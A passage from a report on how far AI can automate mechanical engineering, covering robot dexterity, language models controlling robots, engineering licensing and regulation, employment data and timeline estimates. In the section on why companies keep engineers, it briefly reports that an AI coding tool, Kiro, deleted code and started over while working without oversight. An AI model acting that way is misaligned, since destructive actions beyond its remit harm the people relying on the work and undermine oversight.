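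Engineers already get most of their evidence about a new digital circuit from software, so robotics does not limit AI in this part of chip design. AI could likewise rely mostly on software to design mechanical parts that can be simulated accurately, such as a bracket under a steady load, but not yet parts that rub or wear.

### Where the trials fall on the four levels

These trials do not fit the levels of automation perfectly. ChatGPT came closest to level 3, where people build a design that no engineer has reviewed, because its helpers were told not to judge its ideas. But this was only with a simple device, where mistakes had almost no consequences. Engineers checked more when the product was more valuable, and AMD and Mazda had good reason to be careful.

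The Georgia agent did the physical work of level 4, but with human oversight, because a person approved its plan first. The person changed nothing, so skipping the approval would have led to the same board. Skipping it would be a small change for a harmless filter on a laboratory bench, but a much bigger one for equipment connected to the electricity grid.

| Trial | Design | Building and testing | Time | Closest level |
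|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dart launcher, 2023 | ChatGPT, with one prompt from the organisers to try another idea | Two graduates built it; the organisers measured the final shot | 48 hours | 3 |
| OpenAI's voice device, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with several rounds of revision | A contract manufacturer built it; the tester is unclear | Less than a week for design; less than a month for prototypes | 2, or 3 if Astra worked out the corrections itself |
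| MIT jet engines, 2026 | Students, with AI and hints from professors | Students and suppliers built them; students and staff ran the tests | Four weeks allotted | 1 |
| Georgia circuit board, 2026 | The agent, with a person's approval | The agent and its machines | 2 hours 39 minutes, excluding design and preparation | 4 for the physical work, but with approval as at level 2 |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, 2026 | Engineers, with AI | Broadcom helped with manufacturing; OpenAI's engineers tested the chips with AI | Nine months from first circuit code to the factory | 1 |
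| AMD's chip improvements, 2026 | OpenAI's model rewrote circuits, which it checked with Synopsys software | AMD sent some of the changes for manufacture | Less than five months | 2 |

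## What robots can do of the physical work in engineering

The robot arm used by the Georgia circuit-board agent mostly had to carry a board between machines, while Turgul's pump needed skilled handwork. How soon AI reaches level 4, where it designs, builds and tests a product, depends on how much handwork the product needs and how well robots can do it.

### Six physical jobs

Fixed automation, meaning machines that repeat programmed movements, already does part of most physical jobs in engineering:

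| Job | What fixed automation can do | What still needs adaptable hands |
|---|---|---|
| Loading machines | Load the same part thousands of times | Load a different part every day |
| Assembling a one-off prototype | Very little | Align, glue and seal parts that may not fit |
| Wiring | Place components on circuit boards | Route loose cables through tight spaces |
| Measuring | Inspect a part once someone has clamped it | Clamp it, and reach awkward places in an assembly |
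| Running tests | Run the rig and record results for weeks | Mount the prototype and connect hoses and sensors |
| Finding faults | Flag readings outside a set range | Take the product apart and feel for what is loose |

Better robot hands may make little difference on a production line, but they could matter more in a development workshop. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes one view of manufacturing in which they would add little, because factories have already divided their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking tasks for people, leaving few jobs that need only dexterity. A development workshop, however, might build three pumps of one design and then change it, so nobody has a reason to program a fixed machine for the job.

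Rivière and Denain also rated how well robots could do particular tasks without human control in early 2026. The tasks closest to prototype work did worst:

- **Assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture** was at an early research stage. In the best demonstration, a robot positioned one kind of plank and a person did all the screwing.
- **Connecting cables inside a computer case** had significant limits even in the laboratory. One robot had inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds each time and the sockets were easy to reach.
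- **Inserting small objects**, such as keys, had similar limits. Robots were typically three to five times slower than people, and nobody had shown that the skill carried over to new objects.
- **Picking up warehouse goods** of varying weight and fragility was in commercial use, with reliability above 99% according to roboticists they interviewed.

Warehouse robots do well partly because a company can arrange the warehouse around them. An engineer can likewise make a product easier for robots to assemble by choosing joints that snap together instead of joints that need glue. So the first product engineered at level 4 is more likely to be something simple to assemble than something like Turgul's pump.

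### From a picture to a movement

Most of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. Developers usually take a model already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them made by people steering the robots remotely. Each recording includes the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the task and the robot's next movement.

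While the robot works, the model receives the current images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". It outputs a short series of movements as numbers. The robot carries out some of them, takes new images and repeats the process. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, for example, plans 50 movements at a time, about one second of motion on most of its robots, and replans before the robot has carried them all out. This lets the robot adjust if the peeler slips.

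A second model often handles the planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model divides a job into steps, passes each step to the model that moves the robot, and tracks whether the step worked. This reasoning model can plan jobs that last several minutes.

Training on robot recordings seems essential. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested its robot model on household challenges that an outside roboticist had proposed, such as using a key and turning a sock inside out. The model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, after less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. A model with the same new data but no earlier robot training never succeeded.

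### Success rates in unfamiliar conditions

"Unfamiliar" can mean a new place, a new robot or a new task, and published studies differ in which of these they test.

| Model | What was new | Practice beforehand | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 2.5, September 2026 | 30 homes | None in those homes | 56% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.7, April 2026 | The robot, for folding shirts | None with laundry on that robot | 80% |
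| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, July 2026 | The SO101 robot | A few hours | 53.3% |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, July 2026 | The Dexmate robot | A few hours | 75.6% |

All these figures come from the companies that make the models. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Google DeepMind's figures are from its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which doesn't give the number of trials. The percentages are all consistent with 45 trials. If there were 45, the true success rate on the Dexmate robot could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 86%.

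The shirt result is the most informative because people took the same test. Ten experienced operators, who had folded shirts by remote control on another robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first try with this one. The model had therefore matched the people it learned from. But the result also suggests that better software can't eliminate every failure, since skilled people controlling the same arms and grippers failed about one time in five.

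Models that control robots have more trouble with new tasks than with new places or new robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports how far an earlier model got through each task on average, which is more generous than a success rate because it counts partial progress. The model scored 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 on tasks that required new movements. Google DeepMind still lists unfamiliar tasks as a weakness of On-Device 2.

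Clear instructions can make up for some missing training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that was asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, despite having almost no training data involving air fryers. Given only the overall instruction, the robot did part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers could then train a planning model on the spoken instructions, so that the robot no longer needed a coach. A researcher at the company said that one early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that half an hour of rewording the instructions raised this to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

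An AI system that has designed a pump could also write the assembly steps for the robot. Written instructions would help less with steps that are hard to describe in words, such as how hard to press a seal into its groove. A new prototype can combine unfamiliar parts, tasks and movements, so robots would probably succeed less often on prototype work than in tests where only one of these is unfamiliar.

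### Language models at the controls

AI systems that design products are mostly general language models, so it matters whether they can also control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested this with twelve models, including some from rival companies. Most of the tests were in simulation.

In the arm tests, a language model used images of a simulated kitchen to choose each movement of a gripper in tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model made 200 attempts. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 (5.5%), and several completed none. Newer models were much better at reaching and grasping the right object, but usually failed before finishing the task.

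Berman and colleagues gave the models a simple tool, a cursor they could place on the gripper's camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% over 50 attempts at ten of the tasks. Longer reasoning made little difference for most models, which suggests that their main difficulty was knowing where things were.

The researchers also let the language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. Every language model did far better this way than alone, but worse than MolmoAct did without supervision, because the language models overruled good movements. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete on its own, the strongest language models helped, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of the 36 attempts.

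Legged robots were harder to control. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Real-time control takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models responded. No model got a real four-legged robot to complete a lap of the office corridors using vision alone. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a glass door because it mistook a reflection for the target.

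Despite these results, an AI engineer may not have to wait for language models to control motors well. The Georgia agent ran its bench by writing software for machines that already worked, which is closer to supervising a trained robot than to moving each joint. The models Berman and colleagues tested also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores are probably out of date.

### Building blocks and pool balls

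Other researchers have tested whether AI systems understand the physical world well enough to decide what to do in it. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) describes BuilderBench, a set of over 50 simulated tasks in which an AI agent uses a robot arm to build structures from cubes. The agent can give commands such as "pick up this cube and place it there", so it doesn't need fine motor control. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved many of the easy tasks but failed the hard ones.

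In one hard task, two cubes have to sit side by side on top of a third, like a letter T. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies above the edge of the lower one, and the first upper cube falls off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because it then extends 2.8 centimetres from its centre under each upper cube instead of 2, which is far enough to support both. Claude had three attempts and kept notes between them. It identified the instability, but its plan was to place the cubes more precisely so that they might steady each other.

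In another task, two cubes had to end up in mid-air, one above the other. The arm could have held both, but Claude proposed in its notes that there was an invisible support, even though a cube had already dropped to the ground at that spot.

Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents choose whatever they think will solve the task immediately, instead of exploring to learn more. This partly supports the claim that an AI system must act on the world to acquire an engineer's knowledge. But the agents could already act, and they failed because they used their attempts badly. The AI models in FunCADBench also picked poor tests when they had to choose their own. Giving such a system a robot would not, on its own, make it run better experiments.

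QuantiPhy, a test from Stanford, measures something simpler. A model watches a video, is given one fact, such as the diameter of a pool ball, and has to estimate another, such as the ball's speed. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) reports that models relied mainly on memorised facts and still gave reasonable answers without the video. When the researchers told them to assume that a car was 6,000 metres long and asked for its width, they did terribly, although they only had to scale up the car's proportions.

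Poor visual estimates matter less on a test bench than for a robot in a kitchen, because an engineer would measure a pump with instruments instead of judging it by eye. Guessing from memory is a more serious problem when looking for a fault. A prototype is faulty because something about it differs from what everyone expected, and a model that reports the expected value will miss the difference.

### A hundred thousand years of data

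Robot developers disagree about whether training data can fix these weaknesses. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he argues that robots have far less data than language models and probably need more, because movement is more complex than language. He does not expect humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years, whereas Levine guessed that a robot could run a household by 2030.

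Goldberg thinks the obvious ways to get more data for training robots all have problems. Videos of people don't show the exact motions of their hands in three dimensions. Simulation has worked for running and backflips but not for skilled manual work. Having a person control a robot remotely gives good data, but eight hours of work produces only eight hours of it.

Closing the 100,000-year data gap would take about 880 million hours of robot data. Collecting it would take 44 years if 10,000 people each steered a robot for 2,000 hours a year, or about 14 months if 100,000 robots worked 20 hours a day and recorded everything. Goldberg recommends the second approach, in which engineers would use conventional methods to make robots good enough to sell, and the robots would then collect data while they worked, as Waymo's cars do.

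Hours alone are a poor measure of how useful robot training data is, because a robot that moves the same box all night learns little after the first hour. When Physical Intelligence left its most varied robot data out of π0.7's training, the model was much worse at new tasks. Data from 100,000 identical warehouse jobs might therefore do little to help a robot assemble prototypes.

Brooks's objection is that human dexterity depends heavily on touch, which the videos humanoid companies collect do not record. More video would not fix that. For example, someone fitting a rubber seal feels it settle into the groove and may not be able to see it.

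People who expect faster progress have several replies:

- **Scale.** Physical Intelligence regards Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data and expects each new skill to need less data as its general model improves. Figure's home trials support this to some extent, since a version of its model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 56%. In Figure AI's *Project Go-Big*, the company also claims that a humanoid learned to navigate from human video alone, but walking to a table requires much less precision than working at it.
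- **Simulation.** Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for the robot's body that learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. This fits Goldberg's view that simulation works for whole-body movement, so it doesn't answer his doubts about hands.
- **Better sensors.** Figure's latest robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. This partly answers Brooks, although old videos still lack touch, so the robots would have to gather that data themselves.
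- **Deployment.** A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders reports better speed and reliability with each new version. It still employs a remote team to step in when the robots fail.

Some tasks have also needed less touch than expected. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key, a challenge whose proposer had called it "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". But the robot had practised with those particular locks, so the result shows only that vision can replace touch for a rehearsed movement, which is easier than fitting a seal for the first time.

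### Reliability over a hundred steps

Building a prototype takes many steps, and a robot can fail at any of them. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%.

The calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the job, but a robot that drops a screw can often pick it up again. Suppose the robot can detect and undo a share *r* of its failures, and retries each of those steps once. If the success rate for one try is *p*, the success rate for the step becomes *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *p*. The table gives the chance of completing all 100 steps.

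| Success per try | No retries | Half of failures can be retried | 90% of failures can be retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 7% | 48% |
| 99% | 37% | 60% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

If a robot succeeds at 99% of steps, catching and retrying 90% of its failures therefore helps as much as making it ten times more reliable. The retries add little time, because the robot has to repeat only about one step in 100.

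Retrying doesn't fix every failure. It can't repair a cracked impeller, and a robot may not know that a seal is badly seated, because the seal can look perfect until the pump is under pressure. Retrying also fails when the same cause defeats every attempt, as when Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Calling a person is often the practical answer, and Amazon's Vulcan warehouse robot does this when it can't handle an item.

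A development laboratory can tolerate more failed builds than a factory, because it needs only a few working prototypes. At a 37% success rate, it would have to build an average of 2.7 pumps to get a good one, which is affordable if the parts are cheap. In a closed loop, detecting assembly errors may matter more than avoiding them, because an undetected error can lead to a wrong design change. If the robot leaves a gap in the glue and the pump leaks, the AI system may attribute the leak to its design and change a casing that was fine.

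### Humanoids in factories

In late 2026, humanoid robots were in use at several factories, but Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) describes most of these deployments as test projects. Customers' payments are seldom public, so the table separates robots that have handled parts for real production from those in trials and those that companies have only announced.

| Status | Site or customer | Work |
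|---|---|---|
| Production | BMW, Spartanburg | Figure 02 loaded parts into welding fixtures for 11 months and contributed to over 30,000 cars; Figure 03 arrived in June 2026 to sort parts |
| Production | ZhaoFeng Mechanical, China | About a dozen Kuavo robots load and unload wheel-bearing parts |
| Trial | BMW, Leipzig | Hexagon's wheeled Aeon helps to assemble batteries and car components |
| Trial | Mercedes-Benz, Germany and Hungary | Apptronik's Apollo robots |
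| Planned | Schaeffler, Germany | First robots between December 2026 and June 2027, starting with boxes; 1,000 to 2,000 worldwide by 2032 |
| Planned | GXO warehouses | Up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years |

The two large orders are uncertain. GXO's depends on successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). The figure of 1,000 to 2,000 robots for Schaeffler is an estimate by the chief executive of Humanoid, the company selling them (Reuters, *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*, 2026). Tesla has started making Optimus in California but may not ship any to customers until 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

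ZhaoFeng's robots have the most detailed record. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that after about 15,000 practice grasps, they succeed more than 98% of the time. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and completed more than 60,000 parts. A skilled worker could load that many in about 250 hours, or roughly six working weeks. So the robots did real work, but far less than a dozen full-time workers would.

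Humanoids still have an advantage in small factories that often change what they make, because a fixed arm can't easily adapt to each new part. Prototype workshops have this problem even more. But ZhaoFeng's robots handle only about ten types of part, all within a known range of sizes, and became reliable after thousands of tries at gripping them. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they can assemble a car's wiring harness, a job that factories repeat every day with the same cables.

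## How long experienced engineers may stay in the loop

Robots that could wire a car or seal a pump would mainly replace technicians. Engineers already do most of their work at a desk, so how long they stay in the loop depends less on robotics than on whether a project still needs their judgement, contacts or signature.

### Why a company would keep an engineer

An AI system may make mistakes that only an expert would notice, such as the clamp that blocked the drill in Karvonen's test. This reason for keeping an engineer ends when a review costs more than the mistakes it prevents. American mechanical engineers earn a median of $50.05 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If overheads double that, a 40-hour review costs about $4,000. Suppose the reviewer catches half of all bad designs. The break-even point is then $4,000 divided by half the loss that a bad design causes when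 it reaches customers. The losses below are invented:

| Product | Loss from one bad design | Review pays if more than this share of designs is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket for the company's own workshop | $2,000 | It never pays |
| Dishwasher pump | $2 million | 1 in 250 |
| Aircraft part | $1 billion | 1 in 125,000 |

A company also has to know that its AI system is this reliable. If the system produces *n* designs in a row without a bad one, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad designs is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 250 takes about 750 good designs in a row, which a large AI supplier could collect within months. Showing a rate below 1 in 125,000 takes about 375,000, and no aircraft maker designs that many similar parts.

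Somebody also has to deal with suppliers and customers, and personal contacts mattered in the MIT jet-engine challenge. This reason for keeping a person on the project will weaken as more suppliers accept orders and questions from software. The person also doesn't have to be an engineer, since a purchasing manager can call a moulding company.

A law or an insurer may require a named person in the loop, however good the AI system is. That requirement would end only if the law or policy changed, so it could outlast any technical need for it.

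Finally, the company may prefer to have an engineer check the work. Amazon's experience with software suggests that this preference can return after a company drops it. Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers* reports that in December 2025, Amazon's engineers let an AI tool called Kiro update some code without oversight, and Kiro deleted the code and started again. In March 2026, AI systems caused Amazon to lose millions of orders within a few days. Amazon now requires its engineers to oversee all such changes and a second engineer to review them. Competition could end this preference if rivals skip the review and their products fail no more often.

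### How people use AI for mechanical engineering

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O\*NET. Singulariki, a website that compiles data on occupations, lists the index's January 2026 figures for mechanical engineering. People worked on the task with Claude in 42% of these conversations and handed it to Claude in 28.8%. The most common use was asking for an explanation.

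The index also includes Claude's own estimates of how often a task still needed a person, which were 76.7% of the time for recommending design changes to fix malfunctions and 97% for technical customer service. If Claude is right, dealing with customers will keep people involved for longer than correcting designs will.

These figures are weak evidence about professional engineers. They come from free and individual paid accounts, and only 48.3% of the conversations were for work, so many users may have been students. Singulariki's two usage tables also give different shares of conversations for design changes, 1.6% in one and 0.7% in the other.

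Companies use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Anthropic's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (March 2026) estimates that a language model could in theory make 94% of tasks in computing occupations twice as fast, while people actually use Claude for 33% of tasks in those occupations. Anthropic suggests several reasons for such gaps, including legal limits, the need for specialised software and the time people spend checking the results. Dezeen's *Architects and engineers among professions most automatable by AI according to Anthropic* (2026) reports that AI's theoretical potential in architecture and engineering is also high, but its effect on jobs has been small.

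Measures of that potential differ widely for mechanical engineers. Singulariki ranks them at the 78th percentile of American occupations for overlap with what AI can do. But it also cites a 2025 International Labour Organization study that gives them an average exposure of 32% and classes most of their tasks as not exposed.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in many occupations. Those with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and awareness of context. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

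They may be right, because senior staff do work that is harder to specify, or they may be overrating skills that took them decades to acquire. The survey can't show which. All respondents had chosen to use Claude, and about 30% worked in computing, so they are also a poor sample of engineers.

### Employment so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that mechanical engineering jobs will grow 11% by 2035, compared with 8% for engineers in general and 3% for all occupations. A year earlier, it had projected 9.1% growth between 2024 and 2034, so its forecast rose during a year in which AI design tools improved quickly.

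This projection is of little use for judging AI's effects, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the future will behave much like the past and adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing. The bureau admits that AI could speed up progress beyond its past pace. Anthropic notes that the government's past forecasts for occupations got the direction of change right but added little to a straight-line extrapolation.

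In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations into four levels of exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a high level is not a forecast of job losses. Three of its five sources rate what AI could do in theory, and those three cover AI only up to mid-2023.

The clearest signs of an effect are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6–16%, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of its peers. Anthropic, using separate data from a government household survey, found that young people had become about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation. It found no such drop among workers over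 25.

Anthropic's result is only just statistically significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college. Neither study is specifically about mechanical engineers, who may not be in the most exposed group. Still, people's expectations are consistent with both studies. In Anthropic's June survey, more than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

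### Where the next reviewers will come from

If AI takes over designing simple parts and doing routine calculations, companies will need fewer junior engineers. But engineers learn to spot a bad design by making and correcting many small designs of their own, so companies that hire fewer juniors may later run short of people who can review the AI's work.

The shortage would be slow to appear. In a hypothetical industry with 100,000 engineers spread evenly across 40-year careers, 2,500 join and 2,500 retire every year. If reviewing takes 15 years' experience, 62,500 of them can do it. If the industry halved its hiring in 2027, the number of qualified reviewers would not change until 2042, because everyone due to qualify before then would already have started work. After that, only 1,250 people would qualify each year while 2,500 retired, leaving 50,000 reviewers by 2052. If hiring had stopped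 completely, there would be 37,500.

Some engineers leave the occupation before 40 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 17,800 openings for mechanical engineers a year, about 3,350 of them from growth. The other 14,450 or so replace people who retire or change occupations. That is nearly 5% of the workforce each year, about twice the rate in the example, so the supply of experienced engineers could shrink faster.

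An individual company has little reason to prevent this, because a competitor can hire away the junior engineers it has paid to train. Companies that expect AI to need no reviewers by 2042 have even less reason to pay for training.

The problem may be smaller than the arithmetic suggests. Flanigan's *Embracing AI as Engineering Evolves* cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 71% of corporate leaders said they would rather hire a less experienced candidate with AI skills than a more experienced one without them. Some employers may therefore keep hiring juniors and give them different work. Juniors could also learn faster if AI let them try a hundred designs in simulation and see how each one failed.

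It is unclear whether people learn as much when AI does the work. In the June survey, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and people who handed over whole tasks answered much the same as everyone else. But these are self-assessments, and Anthropic accepts that skills may still erode. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that more capable AI made engineers more productive but was uncertain how they would maintain their technical expertise. A better test would compare how well junior engineers trained with and without AI find faults in the same drawings.

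### What an engineer's seal certifies

A licensed American engineer, known as a professional engineer, can put a seal on drawings and reports. To get a licence, engineers usually have to earn an accredited degree, pass two exams and do at least four years of relevant work. The seal certifies that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work and accepts responsibility for it, but it does not guarantee that the design is right.

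*Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), takes its definition of the term from a model law that state licensing boards use. Responsible charge means direct control and personal supervision. The engineer must take part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them.

This is stricter than level 2, where AI designs and an engineer reviews. An engineer who sees an AI system's drawings only after they are finished has not controlled the work, however carefully he or she checks them. To seal the drawings legitimately, the engineer would have to set the requirements, choose between concepts and follow the calculations as the system produced them. If AI could produce a complete design in an hour, the engineer's participation might take up most of the project's time.

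Professional bodies agree that using AI does not reduce an engineer's responsibility:

- ASCE (2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers, adopted a policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement.
- In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors tells engineers to record the data they gave the AI tool, how they assessed the tool and how they validated its results. The records should support the engineer's claim to have been in responsible charge.
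- ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, lists liability among eight kinds of risk and says that the licensed engineer remains responsible however a project uses AI.
- NSPE goes further, and wants people who develop or deploy AI that directly affects public safety to meet the standards of a professional engineering licence themselves.

These bodies know the work well, but they also represent or regulate people whose jobs depend on the requirement for a licence.

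### Most product design needs no seal

Much of American product design is exempt from engineering licensing rules. Kentucky law exempts engineering "related solely to the design or fabrication of manufactured products", according to a 2012 text published by Justia. Every state except Oklahoma and Arkansas has some form of licensing exemption, according to Machine Design. In 1978, only about 30% of the roughly one million practising US engineers had a licence.

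Mechanical engineers who sell their services to the public need a licence in every state. About 20% of mechanical engineers work for architectural and engineering service firms, where the requirement matters most. The rules for using the same AI system could therefore depend on who used it. An appliance maker could use it to design a dishwasher pump in-house without involving a licensed engineer, but a consultancy that sold the design as an engineering service might need one.

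The societies disagree about whether the exemption should continue. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) recommends abolishing it for anyone in charge of engineering that could affect public safety. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' (ASME) *Industrial Exemption* (2014) supports it, arguing that compulsory licences would burden engineers and companies without making the public safer. ASME said it would reconsider if most states made it easy for an engineer licensed in one state to work in another.

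Exempt products still have to be safe. Bracken, writing for Florida's engineering board, explains that the law protects the public either by licensing the engineer or by regulating the product through safety standards and making the company liable for harm. The second approach leaves the company free to decide who or what designs the product.

### Aircraft and products sold in Europe

Aircraft rules set requirements for the product and put people in charge of judging whether it meets them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often delegates that judgement to engineers who work for the manufacturer, according to Design World's *Should engineers be licensed*. When these engineers sign that a design complies, they answer to the FAA first and their employer second. An AI system could draw the part and prepare the evidence, but it could not sign in their place unless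 the FAA changed how it delegates.

An engineer's signature does not guarantee that an aircraft is safe. The FAA relied partly on delegated engineers to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Machine Design argues that licensed engineers in responsible charge could have prevented the crashes. That is hard to prove, but Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated engineers in 2020. A serious accident involving an AI-designed part could similarly lead regulators to wait years longer before allowing designs that no engineer has reviewed.

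The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of each machine, compile a technical file and issue a signed declaration that the machine complies. An independent body must also check the design of some machines, including those whose safety functions use machine learning that can change its own behaviour. AI triggers this check only when it is inside the machine, so using AI to design an ordinary industrial pump would not by itself require one. Domestic dishwashers come under separate rules for electrical equipment, which also let the manufacturer declare compliance itself.

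The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in complex cases they can presume a defect. The directive doesn't require a person to review the design, but a company that skips the review still bears the full cost of any mistake.

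| Rule | Date | Must a person review the design? |
|---|---|---|
| US engineering seal | In force | Yes, a licensed engineer must control the work throughout, but most states exempt in-house product design |
| FAA aircraft certification | In force | Yes, a person judges whether the design complies, often as a delegate employed by the manufacturer |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Not explicitly; the manufacturer assesses the risks and signs a declaration |
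| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No, it only assigns liability |

Insurers may be stricter than the law. If an insurer charged much more to cover designs that no engineer had reviewed, a company would keep its reviewer to avoid the higher premium. Insurers price risks from past claims, so they would probably be cautious until a few companies had sold unreviewed products for several years.

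### How long regulators took to accept two simulations

Regulators have had to decide whether to accept a simulation in place of a physical test, which required them to trust a new method without the evidence they were used to. Deciding whether to accept an aircraft that no engineer reviewed would require similar trust, but they have never had to make that decision.

The FAA was slow to accept computer analysis in place of physical tests for aircraft seats. Car engineers simulated the crash of a complete car in 1986, and since 1988 the FAA has required new types of airliner to have seats that pass dynamic crash tests. But the FAA did not publish guidance on certifying seats by computer analysis until 2003. Even then, manufacturers could use analysis mainly for changes to a seat design that had already passed physical tests.

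Regulators accepted a simulator for diabetes treatment much faster. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built a computer model of how people with type 1 diabetes respond to food and insulin, so that they could test software that controls insulin pumps. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in January 2008, about a year after the researchers had a working model.

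The year in which each method "worked" is debatable. A 1986 simulation that predicted how a car's bonnet would crumple could not necessarily predict the load on a passenger's spine, so the real delay for seats may have been shorter than 17 years. Two cases are also too few to show what is typical.

The two cases probably differed mainly in what came after the simulation. Pump software that passed in the simulator still had to go through medically supervised trials in people, where doctors could catch a mistake, while a seat certified by analysis could go straight into an airliner. By this reasoning, regulators will accept unreviewed AI designs sooner where thorough physical tests still follow, and much later where the review is the last check.

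### Dates for consumer goods and safety-critical products

Few people have estimated how many years engineers will stay in the loop. The boldest estimate covers all office work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to replace most professional work within 12 to 18 months, according to Fortune (2026). Counting from the article's date, that means by September 2027 at the latest. This looks far too early for engineering, since most companies have yet to automate the tasks that AI can already do.

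Engineers who comment on the subject tend to expect their profession to change rather than end, and they avoid giving dates. Kai Lin Woon of the University of Malaya told Machine Design that reviewing AI's work can slow down complex tasks, although he expects AI to improve and engineers to get faster at checking it. He thinks engineers' work will shift towards defining the goal, the safety requirements and the tests. Brenna Argall, a professor of mechanical engineering at Northwestern University, told Flanigan that computers changed engineers' work after the 1960s without reducing their numbers. The comparison is reassuring only if AI, like earlier computers, still needs an engineer to tell it what to calculate.

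A rough estimate can start from the extrapolation of METR's software tasks, in which AI systems would reach 99% success on a 1,000-hour task between late 2030 and early 2034. Halving the shortest wait and doubling the longest, to allow for errors as large as those in past forecasts, widens the range to between 2028 and 2041.

For the dishwasher pump, a 99% success rate is not quite enough by itself, because review is still worth its cost if more than one design in 250 is bad. Prototype tests would only have to catch 60% of the failures to bring the failure rate down to that level. The company would then want a record of about 750 good designs, and time to see whether seals and bearings wear out early. One to five years seems reasonable for this, since the law does not require a review.

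Makers of aircraft parts and similar products can't accumulate a record of 375,000 good designs, so regulators would have to rely on tests, analysis and gradual extension from less critical parts to more critical ones. The aircraft seat example suggests a delay of 10 to 20 years. The delay could be shorter for products that go through supervised trials before anyone depends on them.

| Type of product | Delay after AI is good enough | If AI is good enough in 2030–2034 | If AI is good enough in 2028–2041 |
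|---|---|---|---|
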